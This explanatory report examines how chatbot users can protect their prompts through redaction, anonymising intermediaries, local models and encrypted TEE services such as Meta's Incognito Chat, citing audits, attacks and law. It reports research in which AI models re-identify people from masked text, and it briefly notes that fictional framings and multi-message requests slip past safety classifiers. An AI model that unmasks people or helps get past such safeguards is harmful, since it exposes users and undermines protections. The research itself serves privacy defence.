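Redaction software finds identifying details in a prompt and replaces them before the text leaves the device. One example is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run on a laptop. According to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), it reads the whole text and estimates whether each word or part of a word belongs to one of eight categories, such as names, addresses, dates, account numbers or passwords. It then chooses the most coherent set of labels, so it treats "12 Mill Street" as one address and not three fragments. Other software can then replace each item with a placeholder.

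Suppose the woman in Ohio types this, under an invented name:

> I'm Laura Benning, 14 Mill Street, policy number 88213507. I've conducted our county youth orchestra here in Ohio for fifteen years and took it to Vienna in September, so I lost track of my bills. I have type 2 diabetes and missed the payment due on 1 October. Can my insurer end my coverage?

A filter that works perfectly on her name, address and policy number produces this:

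> I'm NAME, ADDRESS, policy number ACCOUNT NUMBER. I've conducted our county youth orchestra here in Ohio for fifteen years and took it to Vienna in September, so I lost track of my bills. I have type 2 diabetes and missed the payment due on 1 October. Can my insurer end my coverage?

Anyone could search online for Ohio youth orchestras that played in Vienna that month and check who conducts them. One concert announcement would be enough to link the conductor's name to her diabetes. She could avoid this by leaving out the orchestra, which is irrelevant to her question, and asking, "I live in Ohio and missed the health insurance payment due on 1 October. Can my insurer end my coverage?"

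Redacting a prompt protects a user less than it seems to if she sends it from her own account. OpenAI's account records name her, so a warrant for the account or a referral to the police would still identify her. Redaction mainly protects her from people who get the text without the account, such as human reviewers, the publishers' lawyers in the *New York Times* case or buyers of copied chats. It also protects other people she mentions.

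### Missed details, re-identification and worse answers

How much redaction tools catch varies widely with the text. De Bourcy and colleagues report that Privacy Filter caught 98% of the identifying text in a large standard set of examples. In simple English sentences, it caught 86% of the details when a clue such as "this is my home number" came first, and 58% when there was no clue. It did worst on addresses, catching 41% even after a clue. They state that the filter does not guarantee anonymity.

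Outside tests also found gaps. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured 63% on 100 samples supplied with the filter. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools on 1,000 artificial texts in 25 languages. Of the most sensitive details, including health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, Microsoft's Presidio, which relies largely on fixed patterns, found 7% and Privacy Filter found 57%. Two large hosted models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%, but a user who sends the full text to a hosted model for redaction has already disclosed it.

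The best result in the other direction comes from *SurrogateShield* (2026), which describes a tool that replaces real details with realistic substitutes. Across 1,124 test queries, none of the identifiers on the test's list got through, but the test would not have counted a clue like the Vienna concert, which was not on the list.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tests whether AI models can identify people from the clues left in a text after names are masked. It uses 822 interviews generated from public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. AI models were told to work out who each person was, mostly with web search. After Presidio masked names and other listed details in a sample of 143 interviews, at least one of 12 model set-ups still identified the person in 85% of them, and average accuracy fell only from 75% to 62%. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases,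 such as a job combined with a project and a length of time. Software trained on earlier successful identifications chose better passages to remove, which cut average accuracy to 35%.

The risk to most people is lower than these figures because everyone in the study had a public web presence, and the sample included only interviews that at least one set-up had solved before masking. Someone who has left little trace online would be harder to find. But the woman in the example conducts a public orchestra, and many people have a job, a club or a court record that appears on a website.

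Redaction can also make answers worse, though often it doesn't. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) tried many versions of each prompt and compared the answers to find the least personal detail a model needed to answer as well as before. In open-ended prompts, they could delete 86% of the details for GPT-5 and make another 9% vaguer, but they could delete only 19% for the smallest model. When models had to predict in one attempt what to remove, they usually left in more than necessary, so a user's tool may not do nearly as well.

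How much removing or replacing personal details worsens an answer depends on the task. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* that health details could be irrelevant to an analytical question but mattered when someone wanted sympathetic support. For factual tasks, inventing a substitute health detail did much more harm than deleting the real one. Similarly, without the date in the insurance question, the assistant can't work out whether a grace period has expired, and a false date may lead it to confidently give the wrong answer.

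Liu and colleagues also built a small model that redacts a prompt on the user's device before sending it, then restores the missing details in the reply. In its stricter mode, 40.5% of the sensitive statements still got through. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that such tools give users a misplaced sense of safety. That seems true for users who stop reading their prompts because software has redacted them, but redaction is still useful as a second check after users have shortened a prompt themselves.

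### Anonymising intermediaries

An anonymising intermediary passes prompts to an assistant company without identifying the sender. Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, offers models from several developers this way. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, the service removes the user's IP address before forwarding a prompt and doesn't store chats by default. OpenAI or Anthropic then receives the text with no user account attached. DuckDuckGo says the developer also receives the date, the time zone and, if the user allows it, an approximate city.

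DuckDuckGo's servers receive the IP address and the prompt together, so users have to trust the company to discard them as promised. The company says it would have no chats to hand over under a police warrant, except any that users had shared as feedback. It also keeps encrypted copies for people who synchronise their devices, but it can't read them.

The model company might still hold the text of a chat sent through DuckDuckGo. A warrant for the Ohio woman's ChatGPT account wouldn't reach that text, because the chat isn't in her account. A reverse prompt warrant could uncover it but would trace it only to DuckDuckGo, unless the prompt itself identified her. A court might also order DuckDuckGo to start keeping records, much as a court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting its own.

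Anonymous prompts can sometimes be linked to their author by their content, so DuckDuckGo goes too far when it tells users that nobody can tell whether they personally wrote a prompt. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that represents each conversation's content as a list of numbers and finds the closest match among older conversations whose authors are known. When set to wrongly match no more than 10% of people who had no earlier conversations on file, the method correctly linked at least one anonymous conversation to its author for 50–75% of users of coding assistants, and for up to about 10% of people in a set of general chats. Rewriting and redacting the prompts made little difference.

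The coding group had only about 30 such users. The study gives no evidence that any company does this to Duck.ai's customers. With that many false matches, a link would be weak evidence in court but could still give investigators a lead. The method needs earlier chats under a known identity, so a user can reduce the risk by choosing a model from a company where she has never had an account.

### Local models

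A local model runs on the user's own device, so no assistant company receives the conversation. The user downloads the model and a program to run it, such as LM Studio or Ollama. Small models can run on a computer with about 6 gigabytes of memory, but better ones need a powerful graphics card.

In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, then under $2,500, could run models as good as the best hosted ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The practical gap may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on the tests used to compare them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at four months for the best downloadable models of any size in 2026, but the largest of these don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights and would take up more than a terabyte even when compressed.

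A model from last year can explain an insurer's letter or draft an appeal. It is less suited to hard diagnostic questions and may lack information about recent changes to insurance rules. Connecting it to web search helps with recent changes, but sends the queries and the user's IP address to the search company. Some programs for local models also offer hosted ones, so users should check whether the model they have selected is local.

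The conversation can also remain on her computer. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, typed ten prompts into each of three programs on Windows and Linux and then searched the disks. He recovered every prompt and reply from LM Studio, which saves chats as readable files. Ollama's command line kept the prompts but not the replies. In its interactive mode, llama.cpp left no prompts on disk, though they might still have been in the computer's memory. LM Studio can also keep text from an uploaded document after the user deletes the original.

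Murtuza assumed that the owner hadn't encrypted the whole disk. Full-disk encryption would make such a search much harder while the computer was locked. Automatic backups can still copy the chat files to a cloud company, which police can serve with a warrant. The user can exclude the program's folder from the backup or choose a backup service that can't read what it stores. She would still have to hand over relevant chats in a lawsuit.

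### Which measure affects which route

In the table, "closes" means that the route should no longer yield the conversation, and "narrows" means that it yields less, or for a shorter time. A dash means little or no effect. Each entry assumes that the user takes only that step.

| Measure | Legal order to the company | Police referral | Lawsuit demand to the user | Company's own use | Extensions and brokers | Search of the device |
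|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting chats, files and memories | Narrows | — | Narrows; may be unlawful once she expects a lawsuit | Narrows | — | Narrows |
| Temporary chat | Narrows | — | Narrows | Narrows | — | Narrows |
| Training opt-out | — | — | — | Narrows | — | — |
| Memory off | — | — | — | Narrows | — | — |
| Zero data retention | Closes for most past chats | Narrows | — | Narrows | — | — |
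| Removing extensions | — | — | — | — | Closes for later chats | — |
| Locking the phone and declining searches | — | — | — | — | — | Narrows |
| Automatic redaction | — | — | — | Narrows | Narrows | — |
| Anonymising intermediary | Narrows | Narrows | — | Narrows | — | — |
| Local model without web search or cloud backup | Closes | Closes | — | Closes | Closes outside a browser | — |

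## Services designed so the company cannot read the chat

A local model keeps conversations away from every company, but home computers can't run the largest models. Some companies now run large models on their own servers, inside hardware designed to stop their staff from reading the chats. If this works as intended, the company can't give the text of a chat to police, advertisers or litigants, because it never has that text in readable form.

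### Why end-to-end encryption fails when the recipient is a model

When two people exchange WhatsApp messages, only their phones hold the keys, so WhatsApp's servers carry scrambled text that Meta can't read. This is called end-to-end encryption, and it works because the recipient's phone can decrypt the messages.

An AI assistant's model runs on the company's server. Encryption protects a question on its way there, but something on the server has to decrypt it before the model can answer. In an ordinary service, that gives the company a readable copy. As Christakis and Swire point out, this had an odd result in WhatsApp before May 2026, when Meta could read a question to Meta AI but not a message to a friend in the same app.

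Fully homomorphic encryption would in theory remove the problem, because it lets a server calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the user can open. But it is extremely slow. In early 2026, a research system called Cachemir needed just under 100 seconds on a graphics processor to produce one token (a word or part of a word) from a model with eight billion weights. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take about five and a half hours, and the largest downloadable models have hundreds of times as many weights.

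Companies that want to offer a private chatbot today use trusted execution environments (TEEs), where the model works on decrypted text at close to normal speed. Christakis and Swire call this "operator-blind processing". The encryption is still end to end, but one end is a sealed part of a server in Meta's data centre. The user has to trust the chip makers, the code inside the TEE and the companies that route the message, none of which matters in the same way when two phones encrypt messages for each other.

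### One message through Incognito Chat

Meta launched Incognito Chat in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app on 13 May 2026. It uses a system called Private Processing, which Meta had already built for summarising WhatsApp messages and suggesting wording. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes the system in general. If the woman in Ohio uses Incognito Chat to ask whether her insurer can end her coverage, her message should travel like this:

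1. Her phone gets an anonymous pass from Meta. The pass proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user, but Meta can't connect it to her when she uses it.
2. The phone asks for a connection through a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. Fastly sees her IP address but can't open the request. It strips out the address and forwards the request to Meta, which checks the pass and picks a TEE without knowing whose phone is asking.
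3. The TEE sends the phone a remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which code it is running.
4. The phone checks the proof. If anything fails to match, the phone sends no question.
5. The phone and the TEE agree on a temporary key that only they hold, and the phone encrypts her question with it.
6. The TEE decrypts the question, and the model writes an answer. Safety software inside the protected system can check both.
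7. The TEE encrypts the answer, sends it back and erases its copy of the exchange.

If she asks a follow-up question, her phone has to send the earlier part of the conversation again, because the server has kept nothing.

Remote attestation stops Meta from running ordinary software that copies every message and calling it a TEE. When the protected system starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key unique to that chip. WhatsApp includes AMD's root key, so the phone can check that the signature comes from a real AMD processor. The phone also checks that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has recorded the fingerprint in a log of approved software. The signed proof includes a random number the phone has just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old proof.

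Two parts of the design described in the white paper weaken privacy somewhat. For some features, which Meta doesn't specify, the phone contacts the chosen TEE directly instead of through Fastly. This may reveal the user's IP address to Meta. Also, if the model needs current information, it writes a search query and sends it out of the TEE in readable form, to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search engine. Meta limits queries to 100 characters and five per question, doesn't attach the user's identity, and lets her see the queries or switch search off. A query such as "Ohio health insurance grace period missed payment" would reveal little, but one that repeated an unusual detail from her question could reveal much more.

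### What the auditors found

Meta paid two security firms to examine Private Processing in early 2025. Both looked at the message-summary feature, more than a year before Incognito Chat existed, so their findings are good evidence about the design the two features share but weaker evidence about the current product.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by six consultants from Trail of Bits. They found no sign that Meta could see user data during processing or keep it afterwards, but they did find 28 issues, eight of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains one of the worst. The system loaded some settings after the chip had fingerprinted the software. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to load code that logged every message, and the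 phone would still have accepted the attestation.

Christakis and Swire write that Meta fixed all eight high-severity issues before launch. The auditors' own record is less complete. They list six as resolved and two as only partly resolved:

- Attestation proves that a chip is a genuine AMD processor, but not that it sits in one of Meta's data centres. Meta now publishes a fingerprint of each approved machine's certificate, but outsiders can't tell whether the machines behind them are sound.
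- Outsiders can't rebuild the TEE software from public source code and confirm that it matches what Meta runs, so reading the code alone can't fully reassure them.

Of the other 20 issues, Meta resolved ten, partly resolved two and left eight minor ones open.

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings, 16 of which Meta had fixed by the end of the review. One finding concerned the key that a phone uses to encrypt its request before sending it to Fastly. Meta originally supplied that key, so it could have given one person a unique key and used it to recognise that person's requests. Fastly now distributes the key.

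Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that nobody could feasibly target an individual user, provided that Meta does not collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. Both companies have contracts with Meta but not with WhatsApp's users, so users are relying on the companies' concern for their reputations. Bakos Lang and colleagues also warned that users must trust Meta not to hide anything harmful in the parts it doesn't publish. Meta releases the TEE software to eligible researchers but keeps its models and system prompts private. A system prompt, the standing text that tells a model how to behave, could affect what the model puts in its readable search queries, for example.

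### Rival systems

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which initially handled a few features on its Pixel phones, not ordinary Gemini chats. Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, a co-founder of the encrypted messenger Signal. Lumo, launched in July 2025, comes from the Swiss email company Proton. The table describes these four services as their makers presented them at launch.

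| Service | Who can decrypt a question | What the company stores | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incognito Chat, Meta | The user's device and the TEE | No conversation | Attestation; TEE software, for eligible researchers; two audits of the underlying system |
| Private Cloud Compute, Apple | The user's device and Apple's protected servers | Nothing after the reply | Attestation; a public log and copies of the server software; some source code |
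| Private AI Compute, Google | The user's device and Google's protected servers | Nothing after the reply | A technical description and a commissioned audit |
| Confer | The user's device and the TEE | Chat history, encrypted with a key the user holds | Attestation; published code that outsiders can rebuild and compare |
| Lumo, Proton | The user's device and Proton's servers | Chat history, encrypted with a key the user holds | Code for the apps, but no attestation of the servers |

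Lumo, Proton's assistant, differs most from the others because Proton's server decrypts each question to answer it. Proton promises not to log the chat, and it can't read the saved history afterward. Users are therefore well protected against a later demand for old chats, but they have to trust Proton while the model is answering. Confer also saves chats but can't read them at either stage, which suggests that a service can keep a history without giving up privacy.

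Attestation by itself doesn't guarantee much. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar tested a smaller provider's attestation and found that it didn't cover the software that ran the model and couldn't show whether someone had added a key that allows remote access to the protected system. A service advertised as "private inference" may therefore protect much less than the user assumes.

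When Meta launched Incognito Chat, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered ordinary users a comparable mode. MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg's claim that Incognito Chat was the first major AI product to keep no log of conversations on servers. OpenAI had announced in November 2025 that its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device. Anthropic hosts a white paper on design principles for running models inside TEEs.

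Christakis and Swire think engineering no longer prevents companies from offering chats they cannot read. Commercial interests may be the obstacle now, since OpenAI trains on chats and uses them to choose ads. Anthropic has no ads, but a mode in which it could not read chats would make it very difficult to look for attacks in the prompts it now retains when people use its most capable models.

### Ways the protection can fail

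TEEs are weakest against someone with physical access to the server. In an attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD chips, including some keys used for attestation. An attacker with such a key could make an ordinary computer pass as a TEE. This makes the unfinished fix in Meta's system more important, because if a phone accepted any genuine AMD processor, the attacker could use a chip from outside Meta's data centres. Meta's list of approved machines should make this attack harder to carry out and easier to detect.

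The links between graphics processors are another physical weakness. Bakos Lang and colleagues judged the system safe from eavesdropping there because each model ran on a single processor, and warned that a version using several might not be. Meta now states in its white paper that some uses need several processors, and that the links between them are not encrypted on its current hardware. Meta considers an attack difficult because the links are very fast and nobody sells equipment for tapping them.

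These attacks are a realistic worry for someone an intelligence agency is pursuing, but not for most people with a medical question. A thief or an ordinary hacker would find it far easier to attack the phone. Spyware or a person looking at an unlocked screen can read the chat before the phone encrypts it. The WhatsApp app also performs the attestation checks, so a tampered copy could skip them.

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that someone watching a network could often tell whether a chatbot conversation concerned a chosen topic, using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. Meta left a related issue unresolved after the Trail of Bits audit, because it doesn't disguise the length of the model's replies. Meta argued that an attacker would need a sophisticated method to learn very little about someone unidentified. Bakos Lang and colleagues consider some risk of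 this kind unavoidable.

An eavesdropper could also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later with a quantum computer. When Trail of Bits finished its review, Meta was still working on protection against this.

Christakis and Swire suggest that the user's device could store past chats to make up for Incognito Chat's lack of memory. Police who searched the device might then find the chats.

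### What a legal order can still obtain

A warrant for the Ohio woman's Incognito Chats should produce no text, and a preservation request wouldn't help police either, because Meta doesn't have the text. The company would still have her account records, and according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026), WhatsApp can see that someone opened Incognito Chat. An investigator could therefore learn that she used the feature but not what she asked.

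Some fragments might exist elsewhere. A search engine may keep the queries it received, though these should not be linked to her. If she reported a bad answer to Meta, the company would probably receive that exchange in readable form. Police could look for screenshots on her phone. WhatsApp also lets users turn on detailed reports of what Private Processing has handled, so that they can check the system themselves. These reports are off by default, but if she saved one on her phone, police could find it there.

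These protections do not apply to ordinary chats with Meta AI. Incognito Chat is a separate mode, and if a user forgets to select it, Meta has its usual readable copy of the chat.

### Whether a state could order a change of code

Police who wanted the text of future chats would need Meta to alter the system. Meta could change the software in the TEE to send out copies, but phones would reject the new version unless Cloudflare had logged its fingerprint. Researchers might then notice the change, though perhaps not quickly, since Meta sometimes delays releasing software for up to 90 days while suppliers fix security flaws. A server change would also expose many users at once, because Meta can't direct a chosen person to a chosen machine. A secret change to the WhatsApp app would probably be more practical. Meta writes the app and doesn't publish its source code, and Bakos Lang and colleagues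 note that checking its behaviour would take considerable work.

**In the United States**, the law is unsettled. In February 2016 a California judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone. Also in February 2016, a Brooklyn judge rejected a similar request. Reuters reported in 2018 that another judge had declined to punish Facebook for refusing to wiretap encrypted Messenger calls, but the ruling is sealed.

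An intelligence order would be harder for outsiders to see. Section 702 directives require companies to provide the assistance necessary for collection, and the government could argue that this includes changing code. The auditors' assumption that Meta will not collude with its partners is less reassuring against the US government, which could serve orders on Meta, Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD and Nvidia because all five are American companies.

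**In the European Union**, a production order under the e-Evidence Regulation can't make a company decrypt data, so a member state would have to rely on its own law. French lawmakers rejected a proposal in March 2025 to make encrypted messaging services give investigators access. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the right to private life by requiring the messaging service Telegram to decrypt messages in a way that would weaken encryption for every user. The court was applying the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all EU member states. Forcing Meta to change its TEE software could be challenged on much the same grounds.

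Britain, outside the EU, is the clearest example of a government trying this. In early 2025 it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. A company that can't lawfully keep its privacy promise in one country may remove the feature there.

**In China**, the state would have less need to order a company to change its service, because the rules on reviewing what users type and reporting illegal use make it hard to offer chats the company can't read at all. Software inside a TEE could do the reviewing, but a company that couldn't read the results could hardly report them. The authorities can already require help with decryption in terrorism cases.

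### The safety objection

A company that can't read a conversation can't review it or report it to the police, which could put people in danger. Darren Zhou's messages to ChatGPT about murdering his ex-girlfriend led to his arrest. If he had written them in Meta's Incognito Chat, nobody at the company would have seen them. Child-safety organisations and police have long made a similar complaint about encrypted messaging. With chatbots like this, the company also can't inspect the replies its own product writes.

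Christakis and Swire answer that moderation continues inside the TEE. The developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, such as instructions for building a bomb, and separate classifiers can trigger a refusal even if the model would have answered. The model can direct people to help in chats about suicide and self-harm. The system can also temporarily block someone who repeatedly tries to get round the rules. Meta learns nothing about individual chats. Its white paper describes hiding the amount of traffic to the classifiers because it could reveal their results.

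They concede that this will miss ambiguous requests, fictional framings and harmful requests built up over many messages, but classifiers that a company can supervise miss these too. They also argue that police have plenty of other evidence, including location records, device data and ordinary cloud backups. In their view, the question is whether the benefit to investigations justifies keeping everyone's chats readable, when the overwhelming majority are of no interest to the police.

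This addresses the worry that the assistant will help someone do harm, but not the worry about what a user will do next. A classifier in the TEE could refuse to help Zhou plan a murder, but it couldn't warn his ex-girlfriend. Meta could program the TEE to send an alert when a user makes a serious threat. That would restore some of the protection, along with the false alarms. It would also let some private text leave the TEE, and governments could then ask Meta to release more.

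Meta has its own legal reason to prefer not knowing what users say in their chats. Lawsuits against chatbot companies often depend on what the company knew, as the Tumbler Ridge cases do. Christakis and Swire expect Incognito Chat to reduce Meta's legal risk considerably, though victims could still argue that Meta should have known enough to act. They suggest judging the company by how it designs its classifiers and refusals, since nobody could review its handling of particular chats. That seems workable only if Meta lets outsiders test those safeguards thoroughly, but it keeps the models and system prompts private.

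Meta hasn't applied the same reasoning to all its products. Five days before it launched Incognito Chat, it ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram messages, saying that few people used it. Some outside analysts suspected that the real reason was pressure from police and child-safety groups.
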